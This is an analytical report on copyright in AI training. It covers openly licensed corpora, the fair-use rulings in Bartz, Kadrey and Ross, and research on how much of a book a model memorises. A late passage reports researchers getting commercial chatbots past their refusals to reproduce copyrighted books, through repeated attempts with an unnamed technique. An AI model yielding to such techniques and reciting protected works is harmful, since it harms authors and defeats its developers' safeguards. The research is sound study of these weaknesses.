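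Harvard's collection takes the opposite approach and includes only books and other bound volumes. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Books 1.0*, started with 1,075,899 volumes from the university's library that Google had listed for scanning, and looked up each one in HathiTrust's rights database. They released the 983,004 volumes that had usable text and that HathiTrust listed as public domain, at least in the United States, or as dedicated to the public. They left out about 75,000 whose status was unknown. At least 60 percent of the full collection dates from 1820 to 1920, so a model would learn little from it about the present. The team also released the text on noncommercial terms, at least initially, so a company can't just download it and train on it, even though copyright doesn't prevent this. Microsoft and OpenAI helped fund the project.

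Later collections are smaller and mostly serve one language or region. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, combine 36 billion tokens of Dutch text that no other training corpus contains with much larger amounts of English and code. *The German Commons* (2025) does something similar for German. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) assembles 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918 and publishes a rights review of each source.

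| Collection | Tokens | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | 2.0 trillion | Public domain and open licences, in many languages |
| Common Pile | about 1.9 trillion raw, 0.46 trillion filtered | Same, mostly English, with stricter checks on who granted the licence |
| KL3M | 1.2 trillion | Almost entirely government documents |
| GPT-NL Public Corpus | 0.52 trillion | Permissive licences, with new Dutch sources |
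| Institutional Books | 0.24 trillion | Volumes that HathiTrust lists as free of copyright |
| MixtureVitae | 0.21 trillion | Permissive licences, plus "risk-mitigated" and synthetic text |
| German Commons | 0.15 trillion | Open licences, German |

Stricter licensing rules seem to reduce performance. KL3M excludes even text under Wikipedia's licence, because that licence requires adaptations to carry the same terms, and it came last in the controlled experiment. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a looser standard, which also admits text that has no express licence if the dataset's compilers consider it low-risk. Models trained on this dataset clearly beat those trained on other permissively licensed corpora, and the lead grew with model size. Part of that lead may come from the instruction and reasoning exercises in the dataset.

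### What protected text adds

Comparisons between corpora can't isolate the effect of protected text, because the corpora differ in many other ways. A better method is to train the same model with and without the protected text. Norway's government wanted such evidence for a scheme to compensate authors, and asked its National Library to produce it. The resulting project, Mímir, had the rightsholders' consent.

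De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, built a base corpus of 40 billion words and an extended one of 82 billion that added books and newspapers controlled by publishers. They trained a model with seven billion weights on each corpus for the same number of steps and tested both models on 28 tasks in Norwegian. They then trained the base model further on one kind of protected text at a time. The figures below are average changes from the base model's score.

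| Protected text added | Change |
|---|---|
| All of it (the extended corpus) | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers only | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books only | +3.22% |
| Fiction only | −1.40% |

Newspapers account for nearly all of the gain, and novels seem to do slight harm. But the tests hardly measured storytelling, and the model trained on fiction wrote more varied prose, so the results don't show that novels are worthless to a developer who wants a model to write stories.

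Treating 6.73 percent as the value of protected text has bigger problems. The base corpus included large crawls of the web, which already contained plenty of protected writing, so the experiment measured what publishers' books and newspapers add to a mixed corpus rather than to free text. To keep the balance of languages steady, the researchers also put more foreign text into the extended corpus, so publishers' works supplied only about 26 billion of the 42 billion extra words. The models in the lower rows of the table also had 10,000 more training steps than the base model, which could explain some of their improvement.

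The benefit also shrank under more realistic conditions. When the researchers started from the published weights of Mistral 7B, a model trained mainly on English, the extended corpus made very little difference. They suggest that Mistral may have already seen so much text that more of any kind added little, or that it may have trained on similar protected material, which its developer has not disclosed. The Mímir results don't show whether a developer can replace publishers' works with sheer volume, as the first explanation implies, or whether both models in the comparison had trained on protected text, as the second implies.

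### One book and a whole category

These experiments measure the effect of whole categories of text. The effect of a single work is almost certainly too small to detect. An average book in the Norwegian collection has about 37,000 words, or one part in two million of the extended corpus. When Kandpal and colleagues retrained Comma with different settings, its average score ranged from 53.5 to 53.8 percent, and the effect of one book would be hard to distinguish from that variation. A particular book may still matter a great deal for questions about that book, but general tests rarely include such questions.

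A category can be valuable even though each work in it adds almost nothing, because the works substitute for one another. If a developer drops one newspaper, the model can learn the same vocabulary and much of the same news from the others, but dropping them all leaves no substitutes. Mímir provided an accidental example of this substitution when some rightsholders, after seeing the results, objected to the researchers' plan to release the base models. The team removed about a billion words of newspapers and trained replacements, which performed about as well as the originals.

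A developer can depend on newspapers as a group and still truthfully tell each one that its archive makes no measurable difference. A price based on what each work adds by itself would be near zero for every owner, and the total would be far below what the category is worth. Dividing the category's value among its owners would give a higher price, but someone would have to choose a rule for dividing it.

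### What sorting leaves behind

Even a carefully sorted corpus contains some protected text. Kandpal and colleagues mention government reports that quote copyrighted books, and nobody could remove those quotations without reading every document. Licence laundering, in which someone reposts a protected work under a licence they had no right to grant, is a more serious problem because the copy may be a whole work. The team warns that finding every such copy is very hard. Licence labels can also go out of date, since owners sometimes change their licences and the team collected most of its material in late 2024.

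Text written by other models is a newer difficulty. If a model trained on protected novels writes short stories, it is unclear whether anyone can validly put an open licence on them. The Common Pile leaves out datasets known to contain such text, but its curators can't identify every chatbot answer pasted into a forum, and about half of the corpus dates from 2020 or later. Other developers use synthetic text to get around the shortage. *It's All Training* (2026) presents small models trained on an entirely synthetic corpus, grounded in openly licensed encyclopedic sources. The facts in such a corpus may have a clean origin, but its wording comes from the model that wrote it, so assessing the corpus also means examining that model's training data.

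Protected text can also influence a model through supporting tools. Langlais and colleagues corrected badly scanned pages with a program based on Meta's Llama 3, and they say it can rewrite very damaged pages more than correct them. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) released a model trained only on the 1,431 of 2,657 articles that had permissive licences, and withheld one trained on all of them. Even so, the program that chose passages for the released model used word counts from the full set. This is probably harmless, because word counts contain no sentence that anyone could own, but it shows how hard complete separation would be.

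Most open licences also require credit to the author. A developer can easily give credit when it redistributes a corpus, but researchers are still working out how to trace a model's answer to the texts that influenced it. If a court decided that a model's output had to carry such credits, some of today's free text would become harder to use.

### Whether free text can go further

The recent models that Langlais and colleagues reviewed were trained on between 14 and 36 trillion tokens. The seven collections in the table above total about six trillion, even counting the code that the Common Pile discarded and without subtracting the considerable overlap between them. Free text therefore falls well short of the amount that leading developers use.

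This affects small models too. Qwen3's smallest version has only 0.6 billion weights, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces a model with 1.8 billion weights, trained on about 170 billion tokens from the Common Pile. It beat other openly trained models of its size, but not the models in the comparison that were trained on unlicensed text.

Developers could narrow the gap by collecting more open text, much of which has never entered the usual corpora because it sits in PDF files and library archives that web crawlers mostly miss. Langlais and colleagues found that Common Corpus shared less than 1 percent of its domain names with FineWeb's top 1,000 sites. The supply of openly licensed text is also growing. Developers can train on good text more than once, though with diminishing returns, or generate synthetic text if they accept the doubts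 about its origin. They can also buy licences, which would make the training lawful, but the text would no longer be free.

OpenAI's claim of impossibility is therefore too strong for models in general. A mid-sized research team built a free corpus in two years, and its models roughly match small ones from 2023 and 2024, though they are weaker on everyday language. The claim is still plausible for leading models, because no developer is known to have trained one on free text alone and the existing collections are too small for current methods. Money and time could reduce this shortage of suitable text, but nobody has shown how much of the remaining gap they could close.

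## Judging whether the training was fair use

Nobody is known to have trained a leading model on free text alone, so what a developer owes usually depends on whether its copying of protected text was fair use. The same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, so a judge must first identify which use of the work the owner objects to, rather than ruling once on the whole corpus. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which takes OpenAI's side in the New York litigation, gives home recording as an example. In 1984 the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programmes to watch later, but stressed that selling the same recordings might be judged differently.

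A developer of a language model typically uses a novel in four ways. It acquires a copy, perhaps from a shadow library. It keeps the file, sometimes for years. It makes further copies to train a model. It then offers users the model, whose output may resemble the novel. A judge can apply the four statutory factors to each use separately and reach different answers. The federal appeals court in New York took a similar approach in 2015 when it ruled on Google Books, a project that had scanned millions of library books without permission. The court separately considered the search tool, the short "snippets" that users saw, and the copies that participating libraries could download, and found all three fair.

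The outcome depends heavily on whether the judge treats acquiring the novel, training on it and generating output as separate uses. If acquiring it is a separate use, a developer can lose over a pirated download and still win on training. If training and output are a single use, any harm the output does to authors counts against the training. The judges in the three main rulings divided the uses differently. All three rulings came at summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can decide a question without a trial because the parties don't genuinely dispute the facts that matter.

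### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, ruled on a suit by three authors against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022. It later spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept both sets of files in a central library, which it meant to keep indefinitely, and copied selections from it to train its models. Alsup analysed the training copies, the scans and the pirated library separately.

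| Factor | Training copies | Scans of purchased books | Library of pirated books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount copied | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Effect on the market | Favours fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

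Alsup called the training "transformative—spectacularly so". He compared the model to a person who reads books and later writes something new, and thought it would be "unthinkable" to make that person pay each time she drew on what she had read. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies or close imitations of their books, and he said the case would be different if they had. When they predicted a flood of competing books, Alsup compared this to complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write well, and said copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition.

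He approved the scanning for a different reason. Anthropic had bought each printed book and replaced it with one digital copy, so the number of copies stayed the same. The digital copies took up less space and were searchable, and Anthropic did not share them outside the company.

Alsup rejected the argument that Anthropic's plan to train models excused its pirated library. Anthropic could have bought the books, so each download displaced a sale, and it kept books after deciding not to train on them. Buying a printed copy later would not undo the infringement, though it might affect the damages. Anthropic settled these claims before trial.

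Alsup also doubted that a developer could justify pirating books even if it trained on them immediately and then deleted them. But Anthropic had not done that, so he didn't have to decide. His distinction is easier to apply to books than to the rest of a mixed corpus. Nobody sells a beekeeping article on an open web page by the copy, so a developer that saves it has displaced no sale. It is unclear how he would have treated a permanent archive of such pages.

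### *Kadrey v. Meta*

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled for Meta in a suit by thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. Meta had also downloaded books from shadow libraries, to train its Llama models. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training is highly transformative. People read books to be entertained or educated, whereas a model can edit an email, translate a passage or write a skit.

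But Chhabria considered the downloading together with the training, rather than as a separate use, because Meta had downloaded the books in order to train on them. The source of the files could still matter, for example if Meta's activity had helped the pirate sites survive, but the authors had no evidence of this. He left for later a claim that Meta had passed parts of the books to other people while downloading them. His ruling therefore treated the downloads as part of a lawful use, although the other judge had seen them as a probable basis for large damages on very similar facts.

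The authors said that Meta had harmed them because Llama could reproduce passages from their books and because Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected both arguments. Even with prompts designed to extract the text, nobody had got Llama to produce more than about fifty words of any of the books, and he thought the argument about fees was circular. He took a third kind of harm much more seriously, but wrote that the authors had barely given it "lip service".

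Chhabria called this harm market dilution. Someone with a language model can quickly produce an enormous number of books. Even if none of them copies a sentence from an existing novel, together they may take enough sales from human authors that fewer people bother to write. Chhabria expected the effect to vary by author. Readers who want a book by a particular famous novelist will still buy hers, but an ordinary romance or spy novel is more vulnerable, and he worried that the next Agatha Christie might never get noticed.

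Meta won because its expert's analysis showed no effect of Llama on sales of the authors' books, and the authors offered almost no evidence to counter it. Chhabria said that he was not declaring Meta's training lawful, and that these plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments. He expected developers to lose in many other cases, and wrote that they "will generally need to pay copyright holders". Since the suit was not a class action, the result binds only the thirteen authors.

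Sag correctly tells the New York court that two district judges have now found training on books to be highly transformative and ultimately fair. But *Kadrey* should not be read as agreeing with *Bartz* on market harm. Another author with strong economic evidence of that harm could accept everything Judge Chhabria said about purpose in *Kadrey* and still expect to win before him.

### The fair-use ruling in *Ross*

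The Third Circuit reached the opposite result in September 2026, in the dispute over the search tool that Ross Intelligence had trained with Westlaw's headnotes. Ross argued that it used the headnotes only for training and that its users never saw them, since the tool showed only public court opinions. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the court accepted that this "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". But it called the use "minimally transformative at best", because Westlaw used the headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law and Ross used them to build a product that did the same.

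Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains how the court distinguished the precedents Ross relied on, the Google Books decision and a line of software cases. Google's search tool did a different job from a book and could lead readers to buy one, while Ross wanted lawyers to leave Westlaw. In the software cases, programmers had to copy protected code to reach the unprotected parts that make programs work together. Ross used the headnotes because that was quicker than writing its training questions from the ten million free opinions it already had, and the court wrote that ease, unlike necessity, "is not a justification for copying."

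The second factor slightly favoured Ross, because the headnotes were published and mostly factual. On the third, Ross argued that it had copied fewer than one in a thousand of Westlaw's roughly 28 million headnotes. The court replied that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross had not needed any of them.

Brinsa reports that Thomson Reuters won on the fourth factor because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. The evidence for this was unusually good. Montgomery-Reeves recounts that Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, that its executives hoped it would serve as a substitute, and that some law firms switched. At trial level, Judge Bibas had also relied on harm to another, potential market. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, quotes him as saying that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is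 enough", whether or not Thomson Reuters had ever used its data in that way.

Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* describes the oral argument on appeal, where the parties again disputed that potential market. Thomson Reuters said there was plainly a market for training data, since Ross had paid a supplier after failing to get a licence. Ross said that it was the only company to have used headnotes for AI, and that one buyer does not make a market. Thomson Reuters also relied on the burden of proving harm, but the judges doubted that this should decide the matter.

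Some coverage describes the ruling as much broader than it is. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) says the court held that training on copyrighted material is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court did not include that rule when it stated its holding. It said that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose". TechSpot's headline, about training on "someone else's editorial work", is also too broad, although the article explains that the two products competed. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and pointed out that Ross's system created no new expression.

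Campaigners on both sides nevertheless think the ruling matters for generative AI. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) states the view of a rightsholders' group, while the Authors Alliance complains that the court "does a disservice to fair use".

The differences between Ross's case and the generative cases probably matter, but they don't all favor the same side. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, lists three: Ross's system was not generative, the headnotes were not very creative, and the products competed more directly. The direct competition made Ross's case weaker than OpenAI's or Meta's, but the headnotes made it stronger, because the second fair use factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, protects novels more than legal editing. The court's refusal to treat training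 as an end in itself is the part of the ruling most applicable to other cases. The ruling binds only the federal courts of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, so judges in New York and California, where the biggest cases are, can disagree with it.

### Does training have a different purpose from reading?

Developers say that a model is a different kind of thing from a book. The Department of Justice says that an author uses language to entertain or educate readers, whereas OpenAI copies the author's text to build an interactive model by having software learn statistical patterns in vocabulary, syntax and knowledge. Sag places this in a line of decisions going back two decades, in which courts allowed a company to copy students' essays to detect plagiarism and libraries to scan books so that people could search them. In his account, the principle behind these decisions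 is that technical copying is fair if it does not communicate the author's expression to a new audience and does not significantly harm the market.

PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises the brief that the news publishers suing the two companies filed on 23 October 2026. The publishers argue that the companies copy articles for the articles' original purpose, which is to deliver news to readers. They apply this argument to training and to retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up current articles and uses them to answer a question.

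The Copyright Office took a position between the two in its 2025 report. It thought that training a general-purpose model will often be transformative, but how transformative depends on what the developer does with the model. Training is most transformative when the model is used for research or to remove spam, and at best modestly transformative when the model writes things that appeal to the same audience as the originals. The Office also rejected the claim that developers take only unprotected patterns, because a language model learns how authors choose and arrange words, which is what expression consists of. Sag considers the idea of models "absorbing" expression too vague to count. He would judge a model by what it produces in realistic conditions, so expression that never reaches a reader does no harm.

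Much of this disagreement is about how generally to describe the purpose. If the purpose is what the computers do, predicting the next token is nothing like reading the newspaper. But a customer who asks a chatbot to explain yesterday's budget wants the same thing as someone reading the article about it. There is no rule for choosing between these descriptions. The Third Circuit looked at what the customer wanted in the case of Ross, whose product did only one thing. That is harder to do for a general model, because delivering news is a small part of what people use one for. The publishers' description therefore seems to fit retrieval better than training, since a chatbot that fetches an article to summarise it is copying to meet the reader's wish for that day's news and for very little else.

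The publishers have a second argument about purpose, which does not depend on the chatbot resembling a newspaper. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), which concerned a silkscreen portrait of the musician Prince based on a photograph, the Supreme Court said that a copier may need to justify using the particular work it copied. According to PayAuthors, the publishers say the defendants cannot do so, because the defendants' own experts admit that the models did not need news text to generalise, meaning to handle material they were not trained on.

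If the experts did say that, it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement to the House of Lords committee that training without copyrighted material would be impossible. But the admission, as the publishers report it, could mean either that the models did not need any one publisher's articles, which is almost certainly true, or that they did not need newspapers at all, on which the Norwegian experiment gave mixed results. A model trained without news can also generalise well and still know less about the world.

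The argument also creates difficulties for both sides. A developer wants to argue that an owner's text made no difference, and so that it owes the owner little, but then has trouble explaining why it took the text. The publishers want to argue both that their articles were dispensable and that developers should pay well for them. A court could accept both claims, since something can be valuable without being necessary.

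The lack of need hurts a developer more when its purpose in copying is close to the original's. In *Warhol* the Court demanded a strong justification because the silkscreen and the photograph had served much the same purpose, as portraits of Prince for magazines. If training has a very different purpose from reading, that difference provides much of the justification, and the developer need not show that it needed a given text. Google did not need any particular book for its search tool either. If the purposes are close, as in *Ross*, taking text merely because it was convenient looks hard to justify.

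### The argument over market dilution

The Department of Justice makes two objections to Chhabria's theory. The first is that he conflated training with output. The Department argues that training is its own use and reveals nothing to the public, so it cannot supply a substitute for anyone's book. It says a court can separately examine what users later do with the model, output by output.

The filing's other objection would apply even if outputs did count. It argues that harm under the fourth factor means that people buy the copy instead of the original. A new spy novel that borrows no protected element from an older one competes with it only in the way that all spy novels compete, and nobody owns the genre. The filing gives the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. It argues that, on Chhabria's logic, she would have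 owed Hemingway money every time she published.

The Didion example is weaker than it looks. If she infringed anything, it was by typing out Hemingway's stories, and her typing had no measurable effect on his sales, which a judge would consider under the fourth factor. Chhabria had already made a similar objection to Alsup's comparison between training a model and teaching schoolchildren to write. In Chhabria's view, teaching children to write is not remotely like making a product that lets one person generate countless competing books with almost no effort.

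The Copyright Office had published a view similar to Chhabria's about the scale of AI output a month or so earlier. The statute refers to "the effect of the use upon the potential market", which the Office read as covering more than sales lost to close copies. It thought the speed and volume of AI output posed a serious risk of diluting markets for the kinds of works in the training data, but admitted that this was "uncharted territory". Chhabria also conceded that dilution had "never made a difference in a case before". The Department of Justice argues that this lack of precedent is a reason to leave the matter to Congress, and that courts owe the Office's reading no deference.

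The government's argument for separating training from output would be more persuasive if the government applied it consistently. When it discusses market harm, it says that future outputs are "simply not relevant". But when it discusses benefits, it counts outputs, namely the stories, songs and scripts that people will write with the model, as a reason to find the training fair. The Supreme Court has said that judges may weigh the public benefits that copying will probably produce, so the government is entitled to mention them. But if the eventual books count in the developer's favour, it is hard to see why their effect on other authors should be excluded from the start. The objection about similarity is better because it avoids this inconsistency, excluding some harms because of their kind, not their timing.

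Sag, whose brief supports neither party, also objects that dilution harms authors as a group, while copyright gives individuals rights over individual works. As the comparisons of training corpora suggested, removing one book from a corpus changes almost nothing, so no author can show that the use of her book caused the dilution. Courts can partly answer this objection by considering what would happen if everybody did what the defendant did, which makes the relevant copying that of books in general. The Department of Justice accepts that this question can be relevant but says that the resulting competition must still come from the particular use and involve similar works. Sag does allow that what he calls "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances.

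Even a judge who accepts dilution in principle will need evidence that nobody has yet produced in court. The evidence has to show that copying protected books caused the harm, not just that AI-written novels took sales from human ones. This means comparing those AI-written novels with the ones people could have generated using a model trained without the protected books. If that model would have flooded the market just as badly, the copying made no difference. The experiments on free text measured performance on exam questions and coding, so they provide very little evidence about this. The Norwegian model trained on extra fiction wrote more varied prose, which hints that novels help, but this doesn't provide an estimate of lost sales.

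Market dilution is most plausible for genre fiction, how-to books and other works where readers will accept any competent example. It is less plausible for a report of yesterday's council meeting, which a model cannot write from its training alone. A single training run on a mixed corpus could therefore be fair use of some texts and not of others under the same theory.

### Whether lost licence fees count

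Rightsholders also say that unlicensed training deprives them of the fees developers would otherwise have paid. But those fees are a loss only if the rightsholders had a right to charge them, which is what the judge has to decide. Suppose a newspaper starts selling licences to quote a sentence in a book review, at ten dollars each. It now loses ten dollars whenever a reviewer quotes it without paying. If that loss counted as market harm, the newspaper could make an obviously fair use doubtful just by charging for it.

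The appeals court in New York, whose decisions bind Judge Stein in the OpenAI litigation, has tried to avoid this circularity in two ways. In 1994 it held that Texaco's scientists could not freely photocopy journal articles, partly because publishers had already set up a workable system for selling permission. It limited this reasoning to markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. In 2006 it considered a history of the Grateful Dead that reproduced old concert posters at reduced size. The posters' owner sold licences, but the court held that a copyright owner can't block a transformative use, or claim fees for it, by offering to license it.

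Judges have disagreed about whether to count lost licensing fees for AI training as market harm. Alsup and Chhabria found the training highly transformative and refused to count the fees. Bibas found Ross's use not transformative and did count them. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) notes that Bibas faulted Ross for failing to show that there was no potential market for training data. In these cases, the judges' treatment of the fees mostly followed from their decisions about the purpose of the use.

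The Copyright Office thought that the fourth fair use factor should weigh against unlicensed training on a type of work if developers can buy licences for it, or soon will be able to. Where the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable, there is no market to harm, and the factor may favour the developer. Under this approach, a developer training on a mixed corpus might owe money for newspaper archives, which it can license with a few contracts, but nothing for the beekeeper's article or an orphan work, whose owners are too scattered or obscure to sell licences. This is sensible if the aim is to collect money where that can be done cheaply, but less attractive as a way to decide who deserves payment.

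A judge must also decide whether a market for training licences really exists. Sag argues that the deals signed so far don't prove it, because developers signed some of them to get text they could not otherwise reach and others to end or avoid a lawsuit. The Department of Justice observes that publishers can sell live or paywalled content to developers even if training is fair use. This is true, so a large licensing deal is weak evidence of what the right to train is worth by itself. A court would need to see what the contracts grant to separate the value of that right from the value of access. The government takes no position on whether licensing at the necessary scale would be workable. This leaves a gap in its case, because it also says that a duty to license would favour the largest companies.

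### The pending motions

The largest test is the combined litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Both companies have asked Judge Stein to rule for them without a trial. Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports that Microsoft's motion covers books as well as news, and the authors have their own motion. The judge had not ruled on any of these motions by early December.

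Stein has to decide more than whether training is fair. Besides objecting to training and retrieval, the news publishers say they never gave implied permission for copying, because they objected through their terms of use and by blocking crawlers. Stein must also consider how the companies' acquisition of books affects fair use, a question on which Alsup and Chhabria disagreed. Sag urges him to follow neither judge exactly. Sag would not treat downloading from "unsavory sources" as a distinct use, but he would let the lack of lawful access count under the fourth factor. Stein could also find that the parties' experts disagree too much about market harm for him to decide the issue without a jury trial.

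In California, Judge Eumi Lee is considering a narrower record. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) describes the motion that Universal, Concord and ABKCO filed in March 2026 over the lyrics of 499 songs. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Bartz*, the publishers object to Claude's output as well as to Anthropic's training on the lyrics.

Anthropic filed its own motion in April. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports its argument that training on the lyrics was fair use and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces. Anthropic also says it had no particular need for these lyrics, which were a tiny part of a corpus of billions of texts. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) describes the publishers' reply in August that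 a company that did not need the lyrics had no justification for copying them, and that Claude's lyric-writing shows why Anthropic wanted them anyway. The news publishers made the same argument, but it may be stronger here because a song lyric is short and highly creative, and a user who requests a new song about heartbreak is asking the model for the same sort of thing.

Lee's remarks at the hearings don't point clearly in either direction. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that in October she seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics could be fair use, and wondered how to "slice and dice" the case. At another hearing, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports, she called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue. Like every judge in these cases, she has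 to decide how many uses there are before deciding whether any of them is fair. She had not ruled on the motions by early December. Music publishers also brought claims over more than 20,000 songs, which a California federal judge dismissed while allowing them to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

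## Judging whether the model or its outputs contain the works

A ruling that training was fair use covers the copies a developer made to train the model, but it may not cover the model itself. If the weights hold a copy of a novel, the developer makes another copy whenever it moves the model to a new server, and distributes one whenever it publishes the weights. Its liability could therefore continue long after training ended, and a court could order it to change or destroy the model. Where the training took place would also matter less, because a developer that trained lawfully in one country could infringe by bringing the model into another.

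*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the legal liability could be. The paper conservatively assumes that people have downloaded Meta's Llama 3.1 70B a million times. If the model's weights contain a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Meta may have distributed a million copies of the book.

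### How researchers measure memorisation

Researchers can't find a novel by inspecting a model's weights, so they give the model a passage from the book and check whether it continues with the author's next words. Chance can't reasonably explain a long enough match, so the model must have stored the text. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words, according to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026). Getting text out this way is called extraction. A model may also have memorised text that nobody has extracted.

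Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a passage on one attempt and not on the next. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of the whole passage by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a 90 percent chance, its chance of reproducing the whole passage is 0.9 to the 50th power, which is about 0.5 percent, or one in 200. The chance rises to about 60 percent at 99 percent per token and falls to roughly one in a thousand trillion at 50 percent per token.

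The researchers count a passage as extracted if the model has at least a 0.1 percent chance of producing it, which requires an average probability of about 87 percent per token. To check that this threshold excludes lucky guesses, they tested Llama models on books published after Meta had trained them. In one such novel, every passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations had a probability more than a trillion times smaller than the threshold.

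### What the experiments found

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, the pirated collection included in the Pile. For each book, they calculated how much of the text lay in passages that a model could reproduce. The table shows the results for two books, counting only passages that a model had at least a 1 percent chance of reproducing.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
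|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Most of the 200 books were closer to *Sandman Slim*. Even from Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers could extract less than 2 percent of most books at their usual threshold. But a model with a low average can still have memorised a whole book. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 percent of passages sampled from across Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

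Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the case that Meta won, wrote *Sandman Slim*. The result for his book supports Meta's position that its models store very little of the plaintiffs' writing. But with longer prompts, the researchers found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by his fellow plaintiff Ta-Nehisi Coates. The test used passages of about 37 words, so it doesn't contradict Judge Chhabria's finding that nobody had extracted more than about fifty words. The results suggest, though, that some of the thirteen authors had a much better argument about memorisation than others.

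These percentages measure what the model has stored. A reader could not easily use the method to get a free book, because the prompts would have to include at least half of the text and some passages might take a thousand attempts. *Harry Potter* was an exception. Starting with only the first few words, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to write out nearly the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They chose this book because the model had memorised it so thoroughly, and they call the result an extreme case.

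Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their developers train them to refuse some requests and may also filter their answers. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave the model a book's opening and repeatedly asked it to continue, counting only nearly exact stretches of at least 100 words. They recovered 95.8 percent of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1.

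Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers used a known technique for getting round refusals, which took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures aren't a fair ranking. Most experiments recovered 10 percent or less, even though the researchers mostly picked books that Llama was known to have memorised. Later models may behave differently.

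*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported a more dramatic figure that has started to attract plaintiffs: commercial models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of a book after fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples. Cooper, who co-wrote both of the studies above, argues that the measurement is invalid. The paper prompted each model with detailed summaries of excerpts from the book, generated 100 answers to each, and counted any matching run of five words. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could match by chance, or because the summary hinted at it.

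Cooper accepts that the same paper's experiments also extracted some unbroken passages of hundreds of words, and thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a great deal of memorised text. But the paper reported no control test on books the models couldn't have seen, so we can't tell how much of the 85 to 90 percent is coincidence. A court should give the long passages much more weight than that percentage.

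### Why famous text is more exposed

Researchers don't fully understand why a model memorises one text and not another, but repetition is part of the reason. A well-known book may appear in a web corpus many times, in pirated copies and in pages that quote it, while an obscure novel may appear once.

Microsoft's Phi 4 shows how much these other copies matter. Its developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, and Cooper and colleagues could not extract any text unique to Coates's book from it. They could still extract a few quotations in the book, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. The model very probably learned these from web pages. Similarly, the seven largest models in the study all memorised the same two famous passages from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which are widely copied online.

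Deleting a book's file from a corpus may therefore protect most of its text but not its best-known lines. Those lines can survive in blog posts or on an openly licensed encyclopedia page, where a filter that removes unlicensed books won't catch them. For the same reason, a chatbot's reciting a famous paragraph of *Beloved* is weak evidence that its developer copied the novel.

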